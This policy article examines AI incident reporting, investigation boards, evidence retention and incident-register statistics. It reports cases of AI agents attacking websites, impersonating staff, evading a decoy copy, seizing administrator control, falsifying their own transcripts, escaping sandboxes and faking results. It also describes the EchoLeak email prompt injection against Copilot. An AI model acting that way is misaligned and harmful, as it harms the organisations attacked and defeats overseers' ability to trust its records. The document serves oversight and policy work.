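Developers had published little about incident reporting before 2026. In its November 2025 review, Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds, but found no information on a serious incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026, OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

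OpenAI's nineteen cases are a substantial record, but outsiders cannot tell how many others the company found and left out. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research, victims, government evaluators and the companies' own announcements, so existing legal duties brought none of them to light.

Two smaller organisations produced what may be the most useful disclosure of the year. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how, in October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for benchmark answers that did not exist. They probed for hidden pages, attempted a database attack and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy of the site.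 The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and returned to the real site twice.

Both organisations published accounts. Trajectory disclosed in its account that a gap in oversight opened when a manager went on medical leave, a detail that legal departments would usually remove. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

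Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That fits their incentives, since an organisation gains little by staying silent about an incident that will almost certainly be discovered. Readers can also check paired accounts against each other, as they could with those from OpenAI and Hugging Face. But Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The incentive also disappears when the victim hasn't noticed the incident.

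Companies have also seen that disclosure can bring official scrutiny, since OpenAI's led to a subpoena from Alabama and formal questions from the EU's AI Office. But Fischer and Presta point out that developers have mostly borne no responsibility for their agents' break-ins. The US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and it is hard to say whose intention an agent carries out when nobody told it to attack. They add that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. So companies in 2026 were mostly disclosing events with limited legal consequences. Their openness is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they would be as open about an incident that killed someone.

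### What a safe harbour for AI could look like

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests an arrangement similar to a bond, in which developers pay money upfront and get it back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith.

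With the figures used earlier, a bond of 40 that a company forfeits when caught would lower the threshold from 25% to 12.5%, as would doubling the penalty. Its advantage over a fine is that the authority already holds the money. But someone would still have to judge good faith, and a bond large enough to worry OpenAI could keep smaller developers out.

Aviation's four conditions are a reasonable starting point for deciding who deserves protection, and three cases from 2026 show where they would need work.

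| Incident | Notice | Would the ten-day rule protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Nine days after Anthropic discovered it | Yes, unless Anthropic should have found it sooner |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | A month after OpenAI discovered it | No |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI contacted the company on the day it says it made the connection | Arguable; staff had seen earlier warning signs in May |

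The phrase "should have known" matters most here because it denies protection to a developer that never checks its logs. The requirement of five years without a violation suits a pilot better than a company running tens of thousands of agents, which will almost certainly have another incident. A better condition might be that the company has fixed the failures it previously reported.

The exclusion for accidents should carry over to AI incident reporting. A safe harbour can cover a harmless escape without taking away anyone's legal claim, but if it covered injuries, victims would lose claims so that the industry could learn.

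### Confidentiality, victims and the public

Hoefer describes the conflict between sharing lessons from an incident and limiting legal liability. A company that reports candidly discloses what failed, when it found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. This information helps people prevent the next incident, but it is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove what the company knew. If both groups will read the report, the company's lawyers have a strong reason to make it vague. Aviation's two million reports suggest that people will describe their own mistakes when they trust the recipient, although nobody knows how many they would have sent to an open system.

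Secrecy also has drawbacks. Someone injured by an AI system may need evidence that the developer had seen the fault before. A hospital choosing between two models cannot tell which has the worse record if the records are confidential. Publicity can also change behaviour in ways that private learning does not, as in the study where data breach reports to state attorneys general were followed by fewer complaints of identity theft. And a company can use a confidential channel to claim that it has "reported" an incident even though the victims have never heard of it.

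Tiered access tries to settle this by giving each group only the parts it needs. A version for AI might look like this:

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people and organisations | What the agent reached, what to change, whom to call | Immediately |
| Regulators and investigators | The full report, with names and records | In stages |
| Other developers and evaluators | How the failure happened and what fixed it | As soon as sharing is safe |
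| Courts | Original logs and messages, but not the protected report | When a judge orders it |
| The public | A dated summary, naming the developer if anyone suffered harm | After a fixed period |

This arrangement is a better compromise than full secrecy or full publication because the groups mostly want different things, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. It also follows aviation in ending anonymity when harm occurs.

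A weakness of tiered disclosure is that somebody has to decide what goes in each tier, and companies will push to move embarrassing facts into the more confidential tiers, perhaps by calling them trade secrets. A fixed publication date would help, with a written reason required for any extension, because otherwise publication could be delayed for years. Regulators also shouldn't promise companies anonymity, because the industry is too small to provide it.

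Sharing reports across borders adds a legal problem, because a US statute can keep a report out of American courts but does not bind a judge in Germany or Australia. Once California sends a protected report abroad, the developer may lose the protection that persuaded it to be candid. Governments would need to agree to honour each other's limits on using reports in court before exchanging full reports. Until then, they could share reports of near misses, since nobody was harmed and secrecy would block few legal claims.

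## Investigating incidents and preserving evidence

Even a candid report contains only what the company knew at the time, and the people who built an AI system often can't say why it failed. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites this case in arguing that investigators should test possible causes against evidence. Public registers can't support such tests, because the news articles they draw on rarely include an agent's logs.

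### Three levels of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation investigators use to study human error. They look for causes at three levels:

- *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the *scaffolding*, the software that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular situation, including the task, the tools and the information the agent received.
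- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, can be analysed at each level. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. At the system level, the scaffolding did not catch the malicious instructions or stop the data from leaving. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

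The remedy depends on which error occurred. Clearer marking of untrusted text might correct the first, while the second would probably require different training. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but outsiders cannot tell from the public advisories whether the fix addressed the right cause. Ezell and colleagues say that to determine this, investigators would need the email, Copilot's outputs and written reasoning, and records of its defences before and after the fix. Written reasoning is useful at all three levels, though it does not always match the process that produced the action.

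Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation system as a model, but their three categories leave out two of its levels, poor supervision and the organisation's own practices. Both mattered at OpenAI, where staff misjudged several warnings before the attack. An investigation that looked only at the agent would miss those failures.

### What to keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in its report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The table follows their recommendations, except for the last row, which is based on the OpenAI case.

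| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | All inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Model and configuration | Exact version and non-sensitive settings | Training records, change logs and secure access to the same version | Whether an update introduced the fault |
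| Prompts | Non-sensitive parts | Full instructions from the developer and the user | Whether anyone told the agent to do it |
| Tools and permissions | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed | How it gained access, what it attempted and any errors | Whether it had more access than the task needed |
| Oversight records | Main alerts and decisions | Who saw each alert, what they decided and why | Whether people could have stopped it sooner |

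Many businesses that use AI could not fill in this table. Amazon Web Services (2026) warned in slides published by NIST that customers lack records of prompts, model versions and agents' decisions, and that this evidence does not exist unless someone collected it before the incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and retrieval queries in its minimum list.

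Complete logs are expensive to store and can contain personal information, so companies delete them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers had agreements under which it kept nothing. Ezell and colleagues support a limited default period, with longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money.

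Thirty days would be too short a time to keep records of internal tests. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to Philadelphia police and about seven months to find one of the break-ins by its models. Customer privacy is a weaker reason to delete test records than customer records, so a rule could reasonably require developers to keep test records for at least a year.

The Hugging Face case also shows that keeping a lot of data isn't enough. The transcripts that OpenAI gave to the METR and Redwood Research investigators had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the sequence and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator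 control of the servers that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy but could not rule it out.

A capable AI agent may be able to edit its logs, so developers need to send a timestamped copy of each action, as it happens, to storage that the agent cannot reach.

### Two models of an investigation board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents in other forms of transport. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it is independent of both the regulator and the airlines. It can subpoena records. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer take part because they know the equipment, but the board excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. US law bars the use of its final report as evidence in a lawsuit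 for damages.

The board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department, but may refuse them. In July 2026, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

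Aviation also has a rule for accidents that involve several countries. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where its operator is based, may each send a representative. AI has no such rule. An agent can run in one country, use a model trained in a second, and harm a company in a third, so governments would first have to agree on how to decide where an incident happened.

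Cybersecurity specialists had long wanted their own version of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a workshop the center held on the idea in spring 2021. That May, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board within the department. Its members came from government and industry and kept their day jobs, and it had no subpoena power.

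The board still completed three reviews. The best known, published in 2024, examined a Chinese-linked intrusion into Microsoft's email service that exposed the accounts of senior US officials. The board called the intrusion preventable. It also found that Microsoft had published a probable cause in September 2023, told the board in November that this account was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly only the following March, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Without questions from an outside body, the inaccurate explanation might have stood for longer.

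The department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese-linked intrusions into US telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so officials could end its work without asking Congress. In November 2026, lawmakers from both parties proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by statute would be harder to dissolve during an investigation.

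### The METR and Redwood investigation

Because no such board existed in July 2026, OpenAI chose its own outside investigators. On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a description of what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. The table compares METR's proposal with what Wijk and colleagues received.

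| | METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Models | Ability to run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model that led the attack |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board's contents |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth |
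| Training data | Searches for earlier examples of the behaviour | Out of scope |
| Planned fixes | A check that they address the cause | Out of scope |

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the misconduct. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope.

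The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

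The investigation added a good deal to OpenAI's account. OpenAI's 37-page report covers events from before the attack to the days after it, while the investigators wrote 91 pages on the agents' behaviour (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). In terms of the three levels of cause, Wijk and colleagues found a contextual factor, which was that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They also found two cognitive errors: the agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assignment. The second error looks like a failure of decision-making rather than of understanding, so clearer instructions alone might not have prevented it.

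The account of system-level causes rests mostly on OpenAI's own statements. Axios reports that the company found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed, but the investigators could not examine this. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

Some readers thought the limits were too tight. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the method "would fail catastrophically" in a more dangerous case. Another found the restrictions surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved incomplete. The investigators had about 285 transcripts at first and substantially revised their report after each return visit.

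*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics also say AI developers depend too much on a few little-known research groups, and ask why they do not use established incident response firms. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, so the criticism only partly applies to this case, although OpenAI chose both CrowdStrike and the outside researchers.

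Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents did much of the analysis, often unreliably, because the transcripts were so long. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They also worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this affected decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators do not have to worry about being invited back, and that independence is the strongest argument for a legal power to investigate, even though OpenAI's cooperation produced useful results without one.

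### The federal practices and what they leave open

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** (1) design technical controls; (2) make staff and the organisation ready to respond.
- **Detect:** (3) monitor for unexpected activity; (4) test and secure the monitors.
- **Respond:** (5) collect, retain and analyse evidence; (6) limit and shut down unwanted activity.
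- **Recover:** (7) verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
- **Report:** (8) coordinate with affected parties; (9) notify the government; (10) share information publicly.

Evidence comes before shutdown in the list, but a company should not leave an agent running inside someone else's system to collect better logs. Preparation can reduce the conflict between preserving evidence and stopping the agent. The agencies recommend mechanisms to block or stop agents quickly, and clear written limits for every task. These limits also help investigators find the cause afterwards.

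Johnson reports that, in the seventh practice, the agencies want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. This practice addresses a mistake OpenAI made in July, when it resumed testing before it had reliably closed off the agents' message board.

Under the practices, notifying victims, the government and the public are separate tasks. The agencies also recommend that companies open a channel for outsiders to report incidents, so that a victim who suspects a developer's AI agent was responsible knows whom to contact, and that they work with independent auditors. Developers face no penalty for ignoring any of these recommendations.

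NIST has published its own list of unfinished work. Its Internal Report 8621 covers a workshop of more than 400 people on managing "super intelligence" (SI) incidents, the term federal documents now use for those involving advanced AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists several areas for future work:

- updating its general guide to incident response;
- new resources to help model developers prepare;
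- monitoring and collecting evidence;
- sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users.

Participants at the 14 May workshop identified the shortage of guidance on evidence two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known case in which responders needed it. The October practices fill part of the gap for training and testing. NIST plans to update *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced a version from 2012. Another 13-year wait would be far too long for AI. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, describes plans for separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from their misuse or malfunction. Rogue agents belong mainly in the second group, with which responders have less experience.

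### What victims need from an investigation

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does advise developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Because it is voluntary, it gives victims no right to the developer's evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning.

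The training organisation SANS asks companies whether their response plans cover a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. It also asks whether they could switch to another AI model if their usual one refused to examine the attacker's files. Safety filters also interfered with the METR and Redwood investigators' analysis, until OpenAI gave them a version without the filters. A victim might not get the same help in time. A reporting law could require developers to promptly give victims a list of the systems, files and passwords their agents reached, along with a contact who can answer technical questions.

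### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope. It notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The Hugging Face case supports some of GovAI's seven recommendations better than others.

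| Recommendation | Support from the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Strong: agents reached the internet in May, weeks before the attack |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Partial: the attack happened during a test, but California's harm threshold would have excluded it anyway |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Strong: outsiders corrected the account of the motive but could not examine training or safeguards |
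| Require more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers | Partial: Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, but agents that evade other controls might evade labelling too |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Strong: the transcripts lacked times, and agents had altered some of them |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Weak: OpenAI disclosed the attack without one, though it might have reported more, or sooner, with one |
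| Require plans to fix failures, check the fixes and share the lessons | Strong: agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI's first response |

Rules on preserving data should come first, because investigators cannot recover logs that nobody kept, and governments can write these rules without first creating a new board. Compulsory investigations also require a definition of which incidents are "sufficiently serious". Gomez and colleagues' immediate triggers, which include loss of control by the developer, would be a reasonable first threshold. They would probably have covered the escape in May, when an investigation might still have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

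## Reading totals and trends from incomplete reports

An investigation can show why one system failed, but not whether such failures are becoming more common. Officials and journalists usually judge that from the totals in public registers, which have grown quickly. The OECD's monitor grew from about 15,600 records in early June 2026 to about 19,500 in early December. More harm may explain part of that growth, but wider use of AI, more press coverage and the way the monitor counts may also contribute.

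### How the main sources count

The OECD's monitor reads the news automatically. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps as they stood in September 2025:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
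3. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from the three top-ranked articles.
5. Software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably become separate events, so coverage of a lawsuit filed months after a death can appear as a second incident.

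The OECD accurately describes *AIM* on its front page as an "automated media discourse monitor". Of the 17 records at the top of the page on 2 December, six were classed as hazards, and all six were warnings, forecasts or plans. One was a former OpenAI researcher's prediction of a collapse in asset prices, and another was a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Both stretch the OECD's definition of a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks appeared in two records, one of which also covered an unrelated test on a simulated network in Britain.

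The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions and human editors. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the number of reports it held by May. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had made 84% of submissions, and that most contributors sent in articles they had come across. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people reads.

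The size of an "incident" also varies within this register. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) has one entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, but two for scammers who used AI-generated pictures of lost dogs to demand money from two Florida households.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. An incident that a company keeps secret therefore falls outside the definition. AIAAIC's scope is otherwise wide, and Agarwal and Nene object to its entries on industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre and on a copyright lawsuit over training data.

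The MIT tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's records, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It collects no incidents of its own, so anyone who cites the tracker and the database as separate evidence of a trend is citing the same records twice.

| Source | What makes one record | Latest total |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles that software labels an incident or hazard | About 19,533 incidents and hazards, early December 2026 |
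| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm, or a group of related ones, as an editor defines it | Incident numbers up to 1828, mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | A public event that caused or could cause harm, with "issues" listed separately | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, September 2024 |
| MIT tracker | A record in the AI Incident Database | None of its own |

### How fast the totals are growing

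The OECD's monitor added about 330 records a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's totals for June and December 2026 imply about 660 a month since then, twice as many. Those figures include hazards, which made up 37% of the records when Mengesha and colleagues counted them earlier in the year.

The AI Incident Database is also growing faster. It held 759 incidents in September 2024 and 1,200 in October 2025. Atherton counted 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months, and 148 from May to July. The database had added another 210 by mid-November, so the pace had risen from about 36 a month to about 60. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that reports in 2025 had passed the full 2024 total by October.

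Newly added incidents are not always recent. The batch for May to July 2026 includes a British man's losses in a cryptocurrency scam that the database dates to 2020. Editors keep adding old cases, so the totals for past years also change, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns.

The same batch contains at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, about a tenth of the total, although fewer than two million people live there. Reports of manipulated videos around an election there had led Atherton to search local news and then work backwards through earlier coverage. This preserved cases that the international press had missed, but Atherton cautions against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. A country ranking based on that batch would have put Kosovo near the top because an editor had searched there carefully.

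The OECD says on an older overview page that the available data show an "exponential increase" in incidents, and on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, because overall AI coverage has grown even faster. But the falling share does not show that AI is getting safer, since more articles about chip prices would also lower it.

### Reports, incidents and the reporting rate

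Any total of reports is the product of three numbers:

**reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents that someone reports**

The two shares multiplied together give the reporting rate. Suppose two countries have the following figures:

| | Incidents | Detected | Reported once detected | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 200 |
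| Country B | 400 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 240 |

Country A has two and a half times as many incidents, but country B looks worse because it detects and reports a larger share of them. If A then passes a law that raises reporting of detected incidents from 50% to 90%, its reports rise from 200 to 360. A newspaper could truthfully write that AI incident reports had jumped by 80% since the law took effect, although the number of incidents had not changed.

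For registers based on news, Mengesha and colleagues break the reporting rate into six stages. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and disclose it. The register then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Losses compound across the stages, so if 80% of incidents passed each one, only about 26% would enter the register.

Reports are also lost unevenly. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can pass all six stages in a day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has named the problem.

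Reporting rates vary widely across older safety systems. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported, but in 1986 congressional auditors found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in US hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. Each report therefore represents about 1.1 incidents in the first case and more than 100 in the second. The auditors also found that more serious device problems were less likely to be reported. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but the 1986 findings suggest that an incident register may miss even the worst cases.

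### Estimating what two registers both missed

Analysts can use the overlap between two registers to estimate roughly how many incidents appear in neither. Biologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one register holds 300 incidents, another holds 200, and 60 appear in both. The second register has found 60 of the first one's 300, or 20%. If it finds 20% of incidents in general, its 200 records imply a total of 1,000. As a formula:

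**estimated total = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000**

Together the registers hold 440 different incidents, so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are in neither register. Chance alone would give the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 810 to 1,190.

The calculation assumes that the registers are independent, meaning that an incident in one is no more likely than any other to be in the second. AI registers aren't independent because they rely on the news. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources.

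Suppose instead that only 500 of 1,000 incidents make the news, and both registers rely only on news reports. The first finds 300 of those 500 and the second finds 200. By chance they will share about 120, and the formula gives 300 × 200 ÷ 120 = 500. This is the correct total for incidents that made the news, but it leaves out the other 500.

Other problems raise the estimate. Two registers will share few records if one concentrates on the Balkans and the other on the United States, even if each covers its own region well. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If an analyst overlooks 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the titles and dates differ, it rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

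An estimate from two news-based registers is therefore probably a minimum, if they cover the same places and someone has matched the records carefully. Adding a list from another kind of source would help more than adding a third news register. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, and confidential reports to regulators could also help, though no list can include incidents that nobody noticed.

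### Counts without miles

Even a complete count of incidents would not show how risky a technology is, because the count also depends on how much people use it. Self-driving cars are a good example, because the law requires companies to report crashes and miles driven are a natural measure of use.

In June 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. The order covers self-driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. A crash can qualify if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had a day to report serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a trip to hospital or an injured pedestrian.

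NHTSA has amended the order several times. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes to five days and reduced the range of crashes that companies must report. A driver-assistance crash no longer had to be reported merely because a vehicle needed towing, and a minor crash of a self-driving car had to be reported only if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000. Reported totals would therefore drop after that month even if the cars crashed just as often.

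The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven. In about the first ten months, manufacturers reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, including 273 from Tesla and 90 from Honda. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare companies. Tesla had many cars with such systems on the road, and they sent crash data back automatically, while other manufacturers often learned of a crash only when a customer complained. In terms of the reporting identity, Tesla probably had both more driving and a higher detection rate.

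Use can also change very quickly. Mengesha and colleagues cite Waymo's announcements that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver by July 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026. If the crash rate had stayed the same, Waymo would have had about as many crashes in those seven months as in all the years before, because its cars drove about as far.

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to test the AI Incident Database, which had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025.

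The two sources barely agreed. Their monthly counts from January 2019 onward had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Allowing for publication delays raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California recorded at least one collision in every month. Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources' phases matched 15% of the time, against the 10% expected by chance.

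The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, because its 75 incidents include some from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The database was also not meant to record every minor collision. Still, the result is strong evidence against using its monthly counts to track the safety of self-driving cars.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was flat, but incidents per million miles fell. McGregor, who worked on the study, uses self-driving cars in his slides as an example of a technology that is getting safer per mile. He may be right, but this study is weak evidence for it because the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

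**Incident counts from inside AI companies also need to be compared with how much the AI is used.** METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The agents escaped sandboxes, gave themselves extra permissions, faked results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR extensive non-public information, so the count could include incidents that no newspaper had covered. But the count alone doesn't give a rate, and 44 incidents in a thousand tasks would be far more alarming than 44 in a billion. If a later report found 88, the increase could be due to more companies taking part or better logs.

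Anthropic's review of its own tests came closer to providing a rate. It found break-ins at three organisations in roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one for every 47,000. Even this rate is unreliable, because the review missed a fourth break-in and agents in a hacking test behave differently from agents doing everyday tasks such as booking flights.

### Are chatbots becoming more dangerous?

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use in a harder case, conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them, and the answer depends greatly on what one counts.

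| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Separate cases among the OECD's records | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
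| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem from the OECD's 77 records, which left three cases. For registers of this kind, the reporting identity therefore needs the number of records per incident as an additional factor.

The estimates in the lower rows start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all the main chatbots, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the responses were harmful. The harmful share fell because OpenAI's newer models did much better in those tests. On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but total harm grew.

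The direction is plausible, but the numbers are uncertain. OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The estimate also uses ChatGPT as a proxy for companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave much worse. Using their own rough guesses about the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use rose, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 32% probability of no clear answer.

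They had less success with crime. They found cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable", because attackers do not disclose how often they use AI and most failed attempts go unreported. This result is still useful because it shows what data a government would need to collect before claiming that AI-enabled fraud was rising or falling.

### Do the labels hold up?

Trends in severe incidents also depend on who rates the severity. For its June 2026 update, MIT asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to rate ten kinds of harm in each of ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a level statisticians usually call "fair". Agreement on the EU AI Act's risk levels was higher, at 0.56.

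MIT then compared eight language models' answers with those the reviewers reached after discussion. Several models matched the human level of agreement on severity, but four did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all the classifications tested.

MIT reported its final scores on only ten incidents, the same ten it had used to improve the instructions. It plans a larger study with separate incidents held back for checking. The human benchmark is a bigger problem for trend charts, because matching two people who often disagree does not show that a model's severity ratings are right. A small rise in "severe" incidents could easily come from a change of model or instructions.

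### What the records are good for

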